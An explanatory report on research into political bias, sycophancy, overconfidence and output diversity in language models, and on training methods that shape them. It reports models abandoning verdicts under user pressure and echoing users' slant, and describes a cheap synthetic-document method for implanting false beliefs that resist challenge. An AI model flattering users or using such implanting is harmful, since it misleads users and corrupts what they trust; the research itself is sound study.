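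OpenAI's models gave different results on writing tasks. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) applied the *IssueBench* method to 107 policy proposals before Sweden's election, giving each of six models 24,717 prompts in Swedish. ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often than the others. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, and Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. The two studies used different languages, topics and versions of OpenAI's models, but they suggest that a model can take sides when a user presses for its opinion and stay neutral when someone asks for an essay.

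Models sometimes volunteer caveats or counterarguments even when the user asks for only one side, rather than leaving the choice to the model as *IssueBench*-style prompts do. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that this happened 42 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.7, 37 percent for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30 percent for Grok 4.3 and 27 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

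Neutrality can also be unstable. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measured models' reactions to politicians' social media posts and found that few neutral answers stayed neutral when the prompting method changed. Most of the stances that stayed the same were for or against.

### Which stage of training narrows the answer?

Base models also produce one-sided text. In *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B continued "Abortion access in America should be" with an argument that it is a right, and "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster. The post-trained version summarized the main arguments about abortion and described Medicare for All neutrally. It was similarly balanced on the other political prompts in a set of 84.

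Frequency matching would predict the base model's one-sided answers. Few people who write "Abortion access in America should be" go on to summarise both sides, so the likely continuation is an argument for one of them. Post-training taught Llama to treat the same words as a request for information, which made one-sided answers less common in this case, at least when the prompt left room for both sides.

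Post-training also makes answers more alike, regardless of their content. Jang and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on five tasks that asked for a random choice from a stated distribution. After post-training, the average distance from the target distribution rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. However, the post-trained Llama did better than its base model on a 70 to 30 split, which it reproduced almost perfectly, with a distance of 0.02. A Qwen model with extra pretraining on code stayed at 0.17, so additional training alone doesn't explain the increases.

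Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3 through the same stages. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the share of the base model's diversity that remained, averaged over 15 tasks, alongside Jang and colleagues' results for the older OLMo 2.

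| After this stage | OLMo 2: distance from target | Olmo 3 Instruct: diversity left (%) | Olmo 3 Think: diversity left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.24 | 100 | 100 |
| Example answers | 0.32 | 62 | 38 |
| Preference pairs | 0.41 | 39 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.44 | 34 | 38 |

The choice of training data seems to matter as much as the stage. Olmo 3 Think learned from example answers by two other models and lost most of its diversity at once. Instruct started from that narrowed model, trained on examples from more sources, and regained a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent of their diversity. Turning off Think's reasoning restored no diversity, so the narrowing was in the weights.

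On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversies, Think lost 78 percent of its diversity. Some of its remaining answers still contradicted each other, but it is unclear whether they expressed different views or were incoherent. Low diversity doesn't have to mean one-sidedness, since a model that always writes the same careful summary of both sides would also score close to zero.

Post-training can narrow a model towards one side or towards neutrality, depending on the training examples. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two popular datasets and tracked their answers to 550 questions about values. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the neutral share of a small Llama model's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks,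 raised the neutral share by one point and the share supporting immigration by 15.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this first stage sets a model's values and that later training on preferences rarely changes them. Their results suggest that preferences play a somewhat larger role. They tried three preference-training methods on abortion, immigration and climate change, and the share of neutral answers fell by 5 to 24 points in all nine cases. The preferred and rejected answers in the standard dataset took nearly the same stances, so raters may have favoured more decisive answers without favouring a side. Preference training could change the model's stance much more when the researchers built pairs of answers that differed in stance.

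In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on answers to survey questions that divided the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied the share of answers taken from one group from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10.

On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the majority. When 70 percent of the answers in the data were Democratic, for instance, more than 70 percent of a model's answers were. Decoding explains part of this, because the main measure counts only each model's most likely answer. But the exaggeration remained when the researchers used the full probabilities or tested the models on the training examples. The cause is unclear, because fine-tuning on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining, and matching the frequencies in the data would not by itself produce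 this exaggeration. Models that reasoned before they answered stayed close to the proportions in the data.

The researchers also tried to undo a lean with further training. A second round of training on example answers worked from every starting point when the new data was roughly balanced. DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to offset a strong lean. In some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no data mixture restored the balance. A lean that enters early in post-training may therefore be hard to remove later.

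### Where does agreement with the user come from?

Timoneda's conversations show that the side a model gives can depend on the user. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested a simple version of this on 106 models with 20 personal choices, such as what to call a cat or which job offer to accept. Each prompt proposed one option and required a yes or no answer. Parikh tested both options of each choice, so a model that always preferred the same option would say yes half the time.

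On average, the models said yes to 41 percent of proposals that ended in "right?" and to 68 percent of those that ended in "maybe?". Parikh calls this difference a confidence gap, where confidence means how sure the user sounds, not how certain the model is. Part of the gap arises because one can consistently agree that either name might be better. But a gap of 20.6 points also appeared when the question was only whether to go with an option.

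Parikh then tested four open models at successive stages of training. None of the base versions had a clear gap (−4 to 5 points), but all the finished versions did (10 to 28 points), so post-training created the pattern in these models. The prompts concern personal decisions and allow only one-word answers, so the results are evidence about sensitivity to phrasing, but little evidence of how firmly a model would state a disputed claim.

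Evidence on sycophancy, a related behaviour, points to an origin before post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 checkpoints from 30 model series. The study gave each checkpoint a short moral story, inserted a verdict as if the model had already written it, and measured how often the model dropped that verdict after the user disagreed. Most series already gave way to users before post-training. Between the base and finished models, the chance of giving way typically rose or fell by only about 11 percentage points.

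In Olmo 3 7B, the effect of a contrary opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of the second stage of pretraining, when the developers introduced text written as instructions and answers. Recent base models have often trained on much more than web pages, so a tendency found in one needn't come from human argument.

Post-training did determine which stories a model changed its verdict on under pressure. When the pressure was a user's contrary opinion, predictions from the base model removed at most 15 percent of the error left after accounting for verdicts that changed without any pressure. Predictions from the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85 to 98 percent, and those from another model trained differently from the same base removed at most 44 percent. In one story, the narrator deliberately bakes peanuts into cookies for an allergic friend. Hermes 3's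 chance of changing its verdict on that story rose from 12 to 94 percent when the user gave a contrary opinion.

Parikh compared two ways of phrasing a proposal, while Huang and Cai measured the effect of disagreement, so their findings are compatible. Together they suggest that models acquire early on a general tendency to follow the user, and that post-training determines when it appears.

The direction of a model's political stances also seems to be largely set before post-training, since Ceron and colleagues found it in most of the base models they tested. Triedman and Shmatikov cite a 2024 study by David Rozado that found base models fairly neutral and fine-tuned ones left-leaning. But base models answer questionnaires erratically, and erratic answers average out near the centre. Pretraining probably supplies most of the direction, while post-training has more influence on whether an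 answer takes a side and how much answers vary.

### Consistent, confident or unwarranted?

A model is consistent if it gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. It is confident if it gives that answer a high probability or states it without reservation. An assistant that always says the evidence on teenagers and social media is mixed is consistent without being confident about either side.

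Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot show whether its answer is warranted, because that depends on the evidence. GPT-5.5 was consistent and firm about climate change, and the evidence supports its answer. Llama 3.1 8B was just as consistent about the penny, but that is a policy question, and seven other models chose the opposite answer. When Grok took the sceptics' side on climate change, its answer was both unwarranted and inconsistent with what it told other users.

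Post-training can raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the calibration error of six open base models and their post-trained versions on the MMLU exam questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model gives its answers and how often those answers are right. The error averaged about 6 percentage points in the base models and 19 in the post-trained ones, rising to 22 with the chat format, which marks who is speaking. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points overall.

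The researchers also showed the post-trained models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident, depending on how the researchers asked, when the answer appeared as their own than when it came from the user. The evidence for the answer was the same in both cases, so the extra confidence was unwarranted.

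Nobody can calculate a calibration error for "abortion should be legal", and for an open empirical question, researchers could only compare a model's confidence with the strength of the studies. But they don't need to know the correct answer to test whether the model's confidence depends on who appears to be speaking. They could present the same sentence about social media and teenagers once as the model's own answer and once as the user's. The evidence would be the same, so any difference in confidence would have to come from the apparent speaker.

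## What should a model say about a disputed claim, and can training bring it there?

Researchers can measure whether a model takes sides without agreeing on what it should say instead, but developers have to decide, because training requires a target. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works on targets that reflect people's disagreements instead of averaging them into one preferred answer. They distinguish three aims: covering a range of views, answering from a stated perspective, and matching the proportions of opinion in a population. Their survey deals with preferences, so it doesn't cover a fourth aim, giving the answer that the evidence best supports.

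### Four answers about fluoride

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether the town should add fluoride to its drinking water. Each aim leads to a different answer:

| Aim | What the chatbot might answer |
|---|---|
| Present the range of reasonable views | Supporters say fluoride prevents tooth decay, especially in poorer families. Opponents say people should choose what they swallow, or that toothpaste already provides enough. |
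| Answer from a perspective the user names, here a libertarian one | The council should leave the water alone, because anyone who wants fluoride can buy toothpaste. |
| Reproduce the proportions of opinion in the town | "Yes" to 60 percent of the people who ask and "no" to the other 40 percent, if that is how residents divide. |
| Give the best-supported answer with its uncertainty | Fluoridation probably reduces tooth decay, though by less than before fluoride toothpaste became common. Whether that justifies treating everyone's water is a separate question. |

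Presenting the range of views suits disputes about values. Wu and Bodhwani call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, a term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. But somebody has to decide which views belong in the range. If the rule is popularity, such as including any view that at least 5 percent of adults hold, denial of human-caused warming gets a place beside the finding itself, which is false balance. A rule based on evidence excludes the denial, but it can't determine whether to include the view that medicating a public water supply is wrong, because no study can test that view. So a developer has to sort disputes into kinds before applying either rule, and people also disagree about how to sort them.

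There is also little research on this aim. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 of the works by aim and by whose opinions served as the standard, counting some works more than once. Only 4 of the 38 resulting entries concern the range of views, compared with 16 for stated perspectives and 18 for proportions.

Answering from a named perspective suits someone preparing for a debate or trying to understand a neighbour. It can even suit a settled claim, if the answer makes clear whose view it presents. The main objection is that the model may produce a caricature. A label such as "libertarian" can change a model's answer a lot, but the new answer may reflect a stereotype instead of what libertarians think, so the change doesn't show that the answer is accurate. A model may also adopt a perspective that nobody asked for, as GPT-5.5 did on abortion.

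Matching proportions has the most exact definition:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and g is the population. The model's probability for each answer should be close to the share of people in g who give it. This suits a researcher simulating a survey, but it is a poor way to advise residents, because each of them gets one unqualified answer and learns nothing about the split. A chatbot could instead report the 60 to 40 split in words. That is useful when the question is about public opinion, but it doesn't show which side is right.

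The choice of population also matters. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other favour an option. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall share right, at 50 percent, but 60 percent of its answers within each group would have to change to match the real people.

Giving the best-supported answer suits settled claims and open empirical questions. It is the only aim that gives a model grounds to say that a popular claim is false. But the model's estimate of the evidence comes from the contested text it was trained on, and post-training tends to make models overconfident. An error would also reach every user at once. The aim doesn't help with the part of a question that concerns values.

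Most questions have both a factual part and a value part. A good answer to the resident would say what the studies show about teeth, with as much confidence as the evidence supports, and then set out the arguments about consent and cost without choosing between them. This is harder when people dispute which parts of a question are factual and which are about values.

### What OpenAI says it wants

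OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announces a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. Two of the new version's five core values bear directly on disputed claims. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "honesty and transparency" includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and "human agency" means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model that privately decides what a person really wants or what society should choose.

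These values suggest a mixture of the first and last rows of the table. Earlier documents are more specific about politics. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* asks for objectivity by default on topics with competing political or cultural viewpoints, and says the goal is to help users explore several perspectives instead of giving them one answer. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reports the same emphasis on neutrality and multiple perspectives. Mowshowitz compared the old and new Specs and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the earlier wording is probably still a fair guide.

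The policy also leaves room for named perspectives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts its rules by how easily others can override them. It explains the need for defaults with the example of political discussion, where a neutral stance can conflict with helping a user explore ideas freely. A default determines what the model does when the user has given no instruction.

Questions with false premises need a different rule, because a model cannot neutrally answer a question such as "Why did scientists invent global warming?" while accepting its premise. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that the company revised its guidance on false or unsupported premises in August 2026.

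### How developers score political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) numerically measures how well models follow the policy. The company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On the topic of the border, for instance, the liberal version asks why the country funds "racist border militarization", and the conservative version says the country "is being invaded".

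Another model, GPT-5 thinking, then marked each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal ones produced the most. The bias was mostly personal opinions, uneven coverage or amplified slant.

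The measure improves on a forced-choice questionnaire because it examines whole answers to realistic questions. Its weakness is that OpenAI defined objectivity, wrote the example answers that illustrate it, and used one of the tested models as the judge. Even those example answers didn't score zero, so small differences between systems mean little.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including code and recipes. If one response in 100 concerned politics, the estimate would be consistent with bias in nearly 1 percent of those.

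Later tests by others found more bias than OpenAI's evaluation did. In Timoneda's conversations, GPT-5.5's position on abortion followed the user's, which OpenAI's criteria would count as both personal opinion and amplified slant. But Timoneda's users pressed for a direct answer, while OpenAI's evaluation used single questions without that pressure, and GPT-5.5 is newer than the models OpenAI evaluated. A good score on single questions is therefore limited evidence of how a model will respond when a user keeps pressing for an answer.

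Anthropic's 2025 evaluation of even-handedness gives a model the same task from each political side, such as arguing for and against a policy, and a grader compares the two responses for depth and quality. This catches a model that writes a thorough essay for one party and a perfunctory one for the other, which scoring each response alone could miss.

### Who checks for false balance?

OpenAI's list of five faults does not include false balance. Its criterion for uneven coverage applies only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so the grader must first judge whether the claim qualifies. If it wrongly treats a settled claim as open, it will penalise the accurate answer. Comparing answers to opposing requests has a similar limit. Equal treatment is a fair standard for essays on tax cuts, but equally strong essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would fail on accuracy.

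Timoneda's test includes climate change as a settled claim, so it directly measures whether models hold to a scientific finding when sceptics ask about it. Grok and Gemma held to it less firmly. The test covers one scientific finding, which models encounter constantly in training, and they might hold even less firmly to a claim with less support in the corpus.

An evaluation has to report both a balance score and an accuracy score. Suppose a test has 50 questions about values and 50 about settled facts. An assistant that presents two equal sides on every question gets the values questions right and the factual ones wrong, and an assistant that always picks a side may do the reverse. Both would then have a combined score of 50 out of 100. Publishing only the results on values would make the first assistant look perfect.

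### Can models tell perspectives apart?

To present a range of views, a model has to recognise whether two passages make the same argument. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 762 short opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a website that organises debates into arguments for and against. They had GPT-4o rewrite each opinion as five longer versions in the style of Reddit comments. On a sample of 100, human raters gave the new versions an average of 4.92 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning.

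Nie and colleagues then set three tasks of 500 examples each. A model had to count the distinct opinions in a mixed paragraph, match a long version to its original opinion, and identify which side a mixed paragraph favoured overall. The table shows four of the 12 models.

| | Exact count (%) | Average error in count | Right opinion (%) | Right side when matching (%) | Overall side of paragraph (%) |
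|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2 | 1.38 | 74.8 | 81.2 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.0 | 0.94 | 71.6 | 81.6 | 72.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2 | 0.97 | 72.0 | 80.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 31.2 | 1.48 | 85.4 | 95.0 | 67.2 |
| Humans | 44.0 | 1.01 | 90.6 | 94.3 | 85.6 |

The paper's description of humans as clearly ahead of every model holds for exact counts, matching opinions and judging whole paragraphs, but not for average counting error, where two models did slightly better, or for picking the right side, where one did. Humans got the exact count less than half the time, which suggests that it is often unclear where one opinion ends and the next begins. Kialo's users drew those boundaries, and another reader could reasonably draw them elsewhere.

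On the 47 examples where all 12 models miscounted the opinions, 71.5 percent of the answers were too high. In one case, eight passages expressed four opinions, and four of the passages reworded a single complaint that schools enforce conformity. A chatbot that made this mistake when summarising a debate could list one side's favourite argument several times and make that side seem to have more arguments than it does. Repetition would then distort how the model describes a dispute as well as which side it leans toward.

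Concessions, which careful writers routinely make, caused many of the other errors. Of the 34 mixed paragraphs that every model misjudged, 20 acknowledged one side before arguing for the other, for example by admitting the health risks of cannabis and then arguing for legalising it.

All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The results suggest that models of that period could usually tell which side an argument was on. They had more trouble distinguishing between arguments on the same side, which a fair summary also requires.

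### Balancing and filtering the sources

The most obvious change to pretraining is to balance the amount of text on each side of a dispute. If a model gives each answer in proportion to its share of the text, equal shares should remove the lean. The best causal evidence is the experiment in which Nadkarni and colleagues weakened a job stereotype by switching pronouns.

For politics, the amount of text involved is small. In Ceron and colleagues' sample of Dolma 3, the surplus of left-leaning documents was 1.67 percent of the total. For the full pool, that comes to

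0.0167 × 9.7 billion ≈ 160 million documents

Finding those documents would be the most compute-intensive step, because language models would have to label the whole pool instead of a sample of 200,000. Balancing left against right also wouldn't help with a dispute such as the one over fluoride, which doesn't follow party lines, so each claim would need its own labels.

Balancing the training data causes a more serious problem on settled claims, where the same procedure that removes a lean on abortion would create false balance. If 97 documents affirm that humans are warming the climate and 3 deny it, giving each side an equal share of the data would teach a frequency-matching model to deny it half the time.

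Training on equal numbers of documents from each side also doesn't teach a model to describe a disagreement. In the fluoride corpus, cutting the documents that say "good" from 700 to 300, to match those that say "bad", raises the share of documents that mention the dispute only from 4.8 to 7.7 percent.

Filtering removes sources from the training data, usually because they are hostile or unreliable. It can reduce some biases, as the experiment on toxic sentences in a small corpus showed, but it makes general performance somewhat worse. It also removes material a model might need to describe the people who hold the views in those sources, and the 4chan experiment suggests that a model that has seen no abusive text can be harder to control later.

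### Adding documents that describe the dispute

If a model describes a dispute more often when its training text does, a developer could write more text that describes it. The fluoride corpus has 1,000 documents that take a side and 50 that describe the dispute. Adding 950 descriptive documents would make the two groups equal, and a model that matches those frequencies would then describe the dispute half the time. Far fewer would be enough if they appeared in the contexts that matter, such as answers to direct questions.

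In the closest experiment, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply a model absorbs false claims from documents written by another model. One of the 24 claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, and had a model turn it into 40,000 documents such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained, to predict the text.

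Slocum and colleagues looked for three signs that the model had absorbed the claim as it would absorb a real fact:

- **Use in other tasks.** The model applied the claim without a reminder, for example when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Resistance to challenge.** It usually kept to the claim when told that its training had included something false, and through four rounds of argument with Claude 4 Sonnet. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.
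- **Similar activations.** Ordinary truth probes generally classed the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false.

Instructing a model to accept a claim produced similar behaviour at first, but the model stopped behaving that way when challenged. Editing the weights directly for each fact worked badly throughout.

The effect depended on plausibility, and claims that contradicted basic science, such as a new law of gravity, were much more fragile. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, the researchers trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events that could have happened but didn't.

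The effect typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. With the total held at 40,000 documents, varying them more hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but made it much more likely to use the claim elsewhere. Clear, consistent statements mattered more than realism. Replacing invented experts with famous ones, or removing them, made no difference, although plainer language weakened the effect on some tests.

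That last result need not contradict the finding that models learn more from sources with a good record. Slocum and colleagues changed only the names in documents that all agreed with each other, while the earlier experiments gave each source a history of being right or wrong, which the model could learn from.

The method is cheap. Writing 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens cost roughly $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, excluding training. At those prices, writing the same number for each of 100 disputes would cost $1,600 to $8,000.

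It is less certain whether such documents would work. Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts, and they name connected systems of belief and beliefs about values as open problems. However, "People disagree about fluoridation, for these reasons" is a plausible factual statement, the kind their method implants best. They also trained the model after its post-training was complete, whereas the effects of documents added during pretraining would have to survive all later training. In the largest models that Graf and colleagues tested, later training removed most of a preference for one company.

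The same ease is a reason for caution, because the method does not favour true claims over false ones. A developer or government could use it to implant one side of a dispute as easily as a description of both, and a user who challenged the model would probably not change the implanted position.

### Labelling text with its source

A developer could also keep the partisan text and label each document by source, such as "campaign leaflet" or "encyclopedia". The label becomes part of the context, so the model can learn a separate prediction for each source without guessing the source from the style. A prompt with the encyclopedia label would then usually lead the model to describe the dispute.

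Experiments with invented newspapers and random source strings show that models use such labels when the labels predict which version is right. A result from Slocum and colleagues suggests a limit. They put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document, left ordinary web pages untagged, and didn't train the model to predict the tag. A model trained without the tag tended to bring up the implanted claim even when answering distantly related questions. Adding the tag made this much less common, but the model still held the claim about as firmly when asked.

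So a label can limit where a model repeats a claim without stopping the model from accepting it. The tag in this experiment didn't indicate whether a document was reliable, and no tagged documents contradicted each other, so a label such as "campaign leaflet" might work better in a corpus with both sides. Still, the experiment suggests that labelling propaganda before training on it may not keep the model from absorbing it.

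A 10-token label lengthens a 500-token document by only 2 percent. Identifying the source is harder, because copied press releases and machine paraphrases don't show where they came from. Users also don't begin their questions with a label, so the developer would have to supply one. Choosing the encyclopedia label over the newspaper label is a decision about how the model should treat disputes.

### Training for varied answers

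Post-training is where assistants lose much of their variety, and the usual objective shows how. Reinforcement learning on human preferences typically maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β, on how far the model moves from its starting point. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two answers that start at 0.7 and 0.3,

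new ratio = (0.7 / 0.3) × e^(d/β)

where d is the difference in reward. If raters like both answers equally, d is zero and the split stays at 70 to 30. If they like "good" slightly more, say by 0.5, its share becomes 79 percent when β is 1 and 99.7 percent when β is 0.1. A mild preference among raters can therefore produce a model that almost never gives the other answer.

A developer who wants variety can raise β or give equal rewards to equally defensible answers. But with a higher β, the model also learns less from rewards on questions with a right answer. Broader training examples help too, as they did for Olmo 3 Instruct. Another approach, Modular Pluralism, which Nie and colleagues cite, leaves the main model unchanged and combines it with models of particular communities, but it requires running several models.

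Variety across users still leaves each user with one side. For a dispute about values, it makes more sense to reward the answer that describes both. A frequency-matching model trained on the fluoride corpus gives "disputed" odds of 50 to 1,000, or 0.05. If raters prefer that answer by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the odds become

0.05 × e^5 ≈ 7.4

and the model describes the dispute 88 percent of the time. The pretraining text doesn't have to contain many descriptions, as long as it contains some and the raters reward them.

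Raters may not reward neutral answers in practice, since training on a standard set of preferences made answers less neutral in experiments by Bhatia and colleagues. Raters would need instructions to reward even-handed descriptions of disputes over values and to mark down even-handedness about settled facts. Without the second instruction, training on their ratings would increase false balance just as efficiently.
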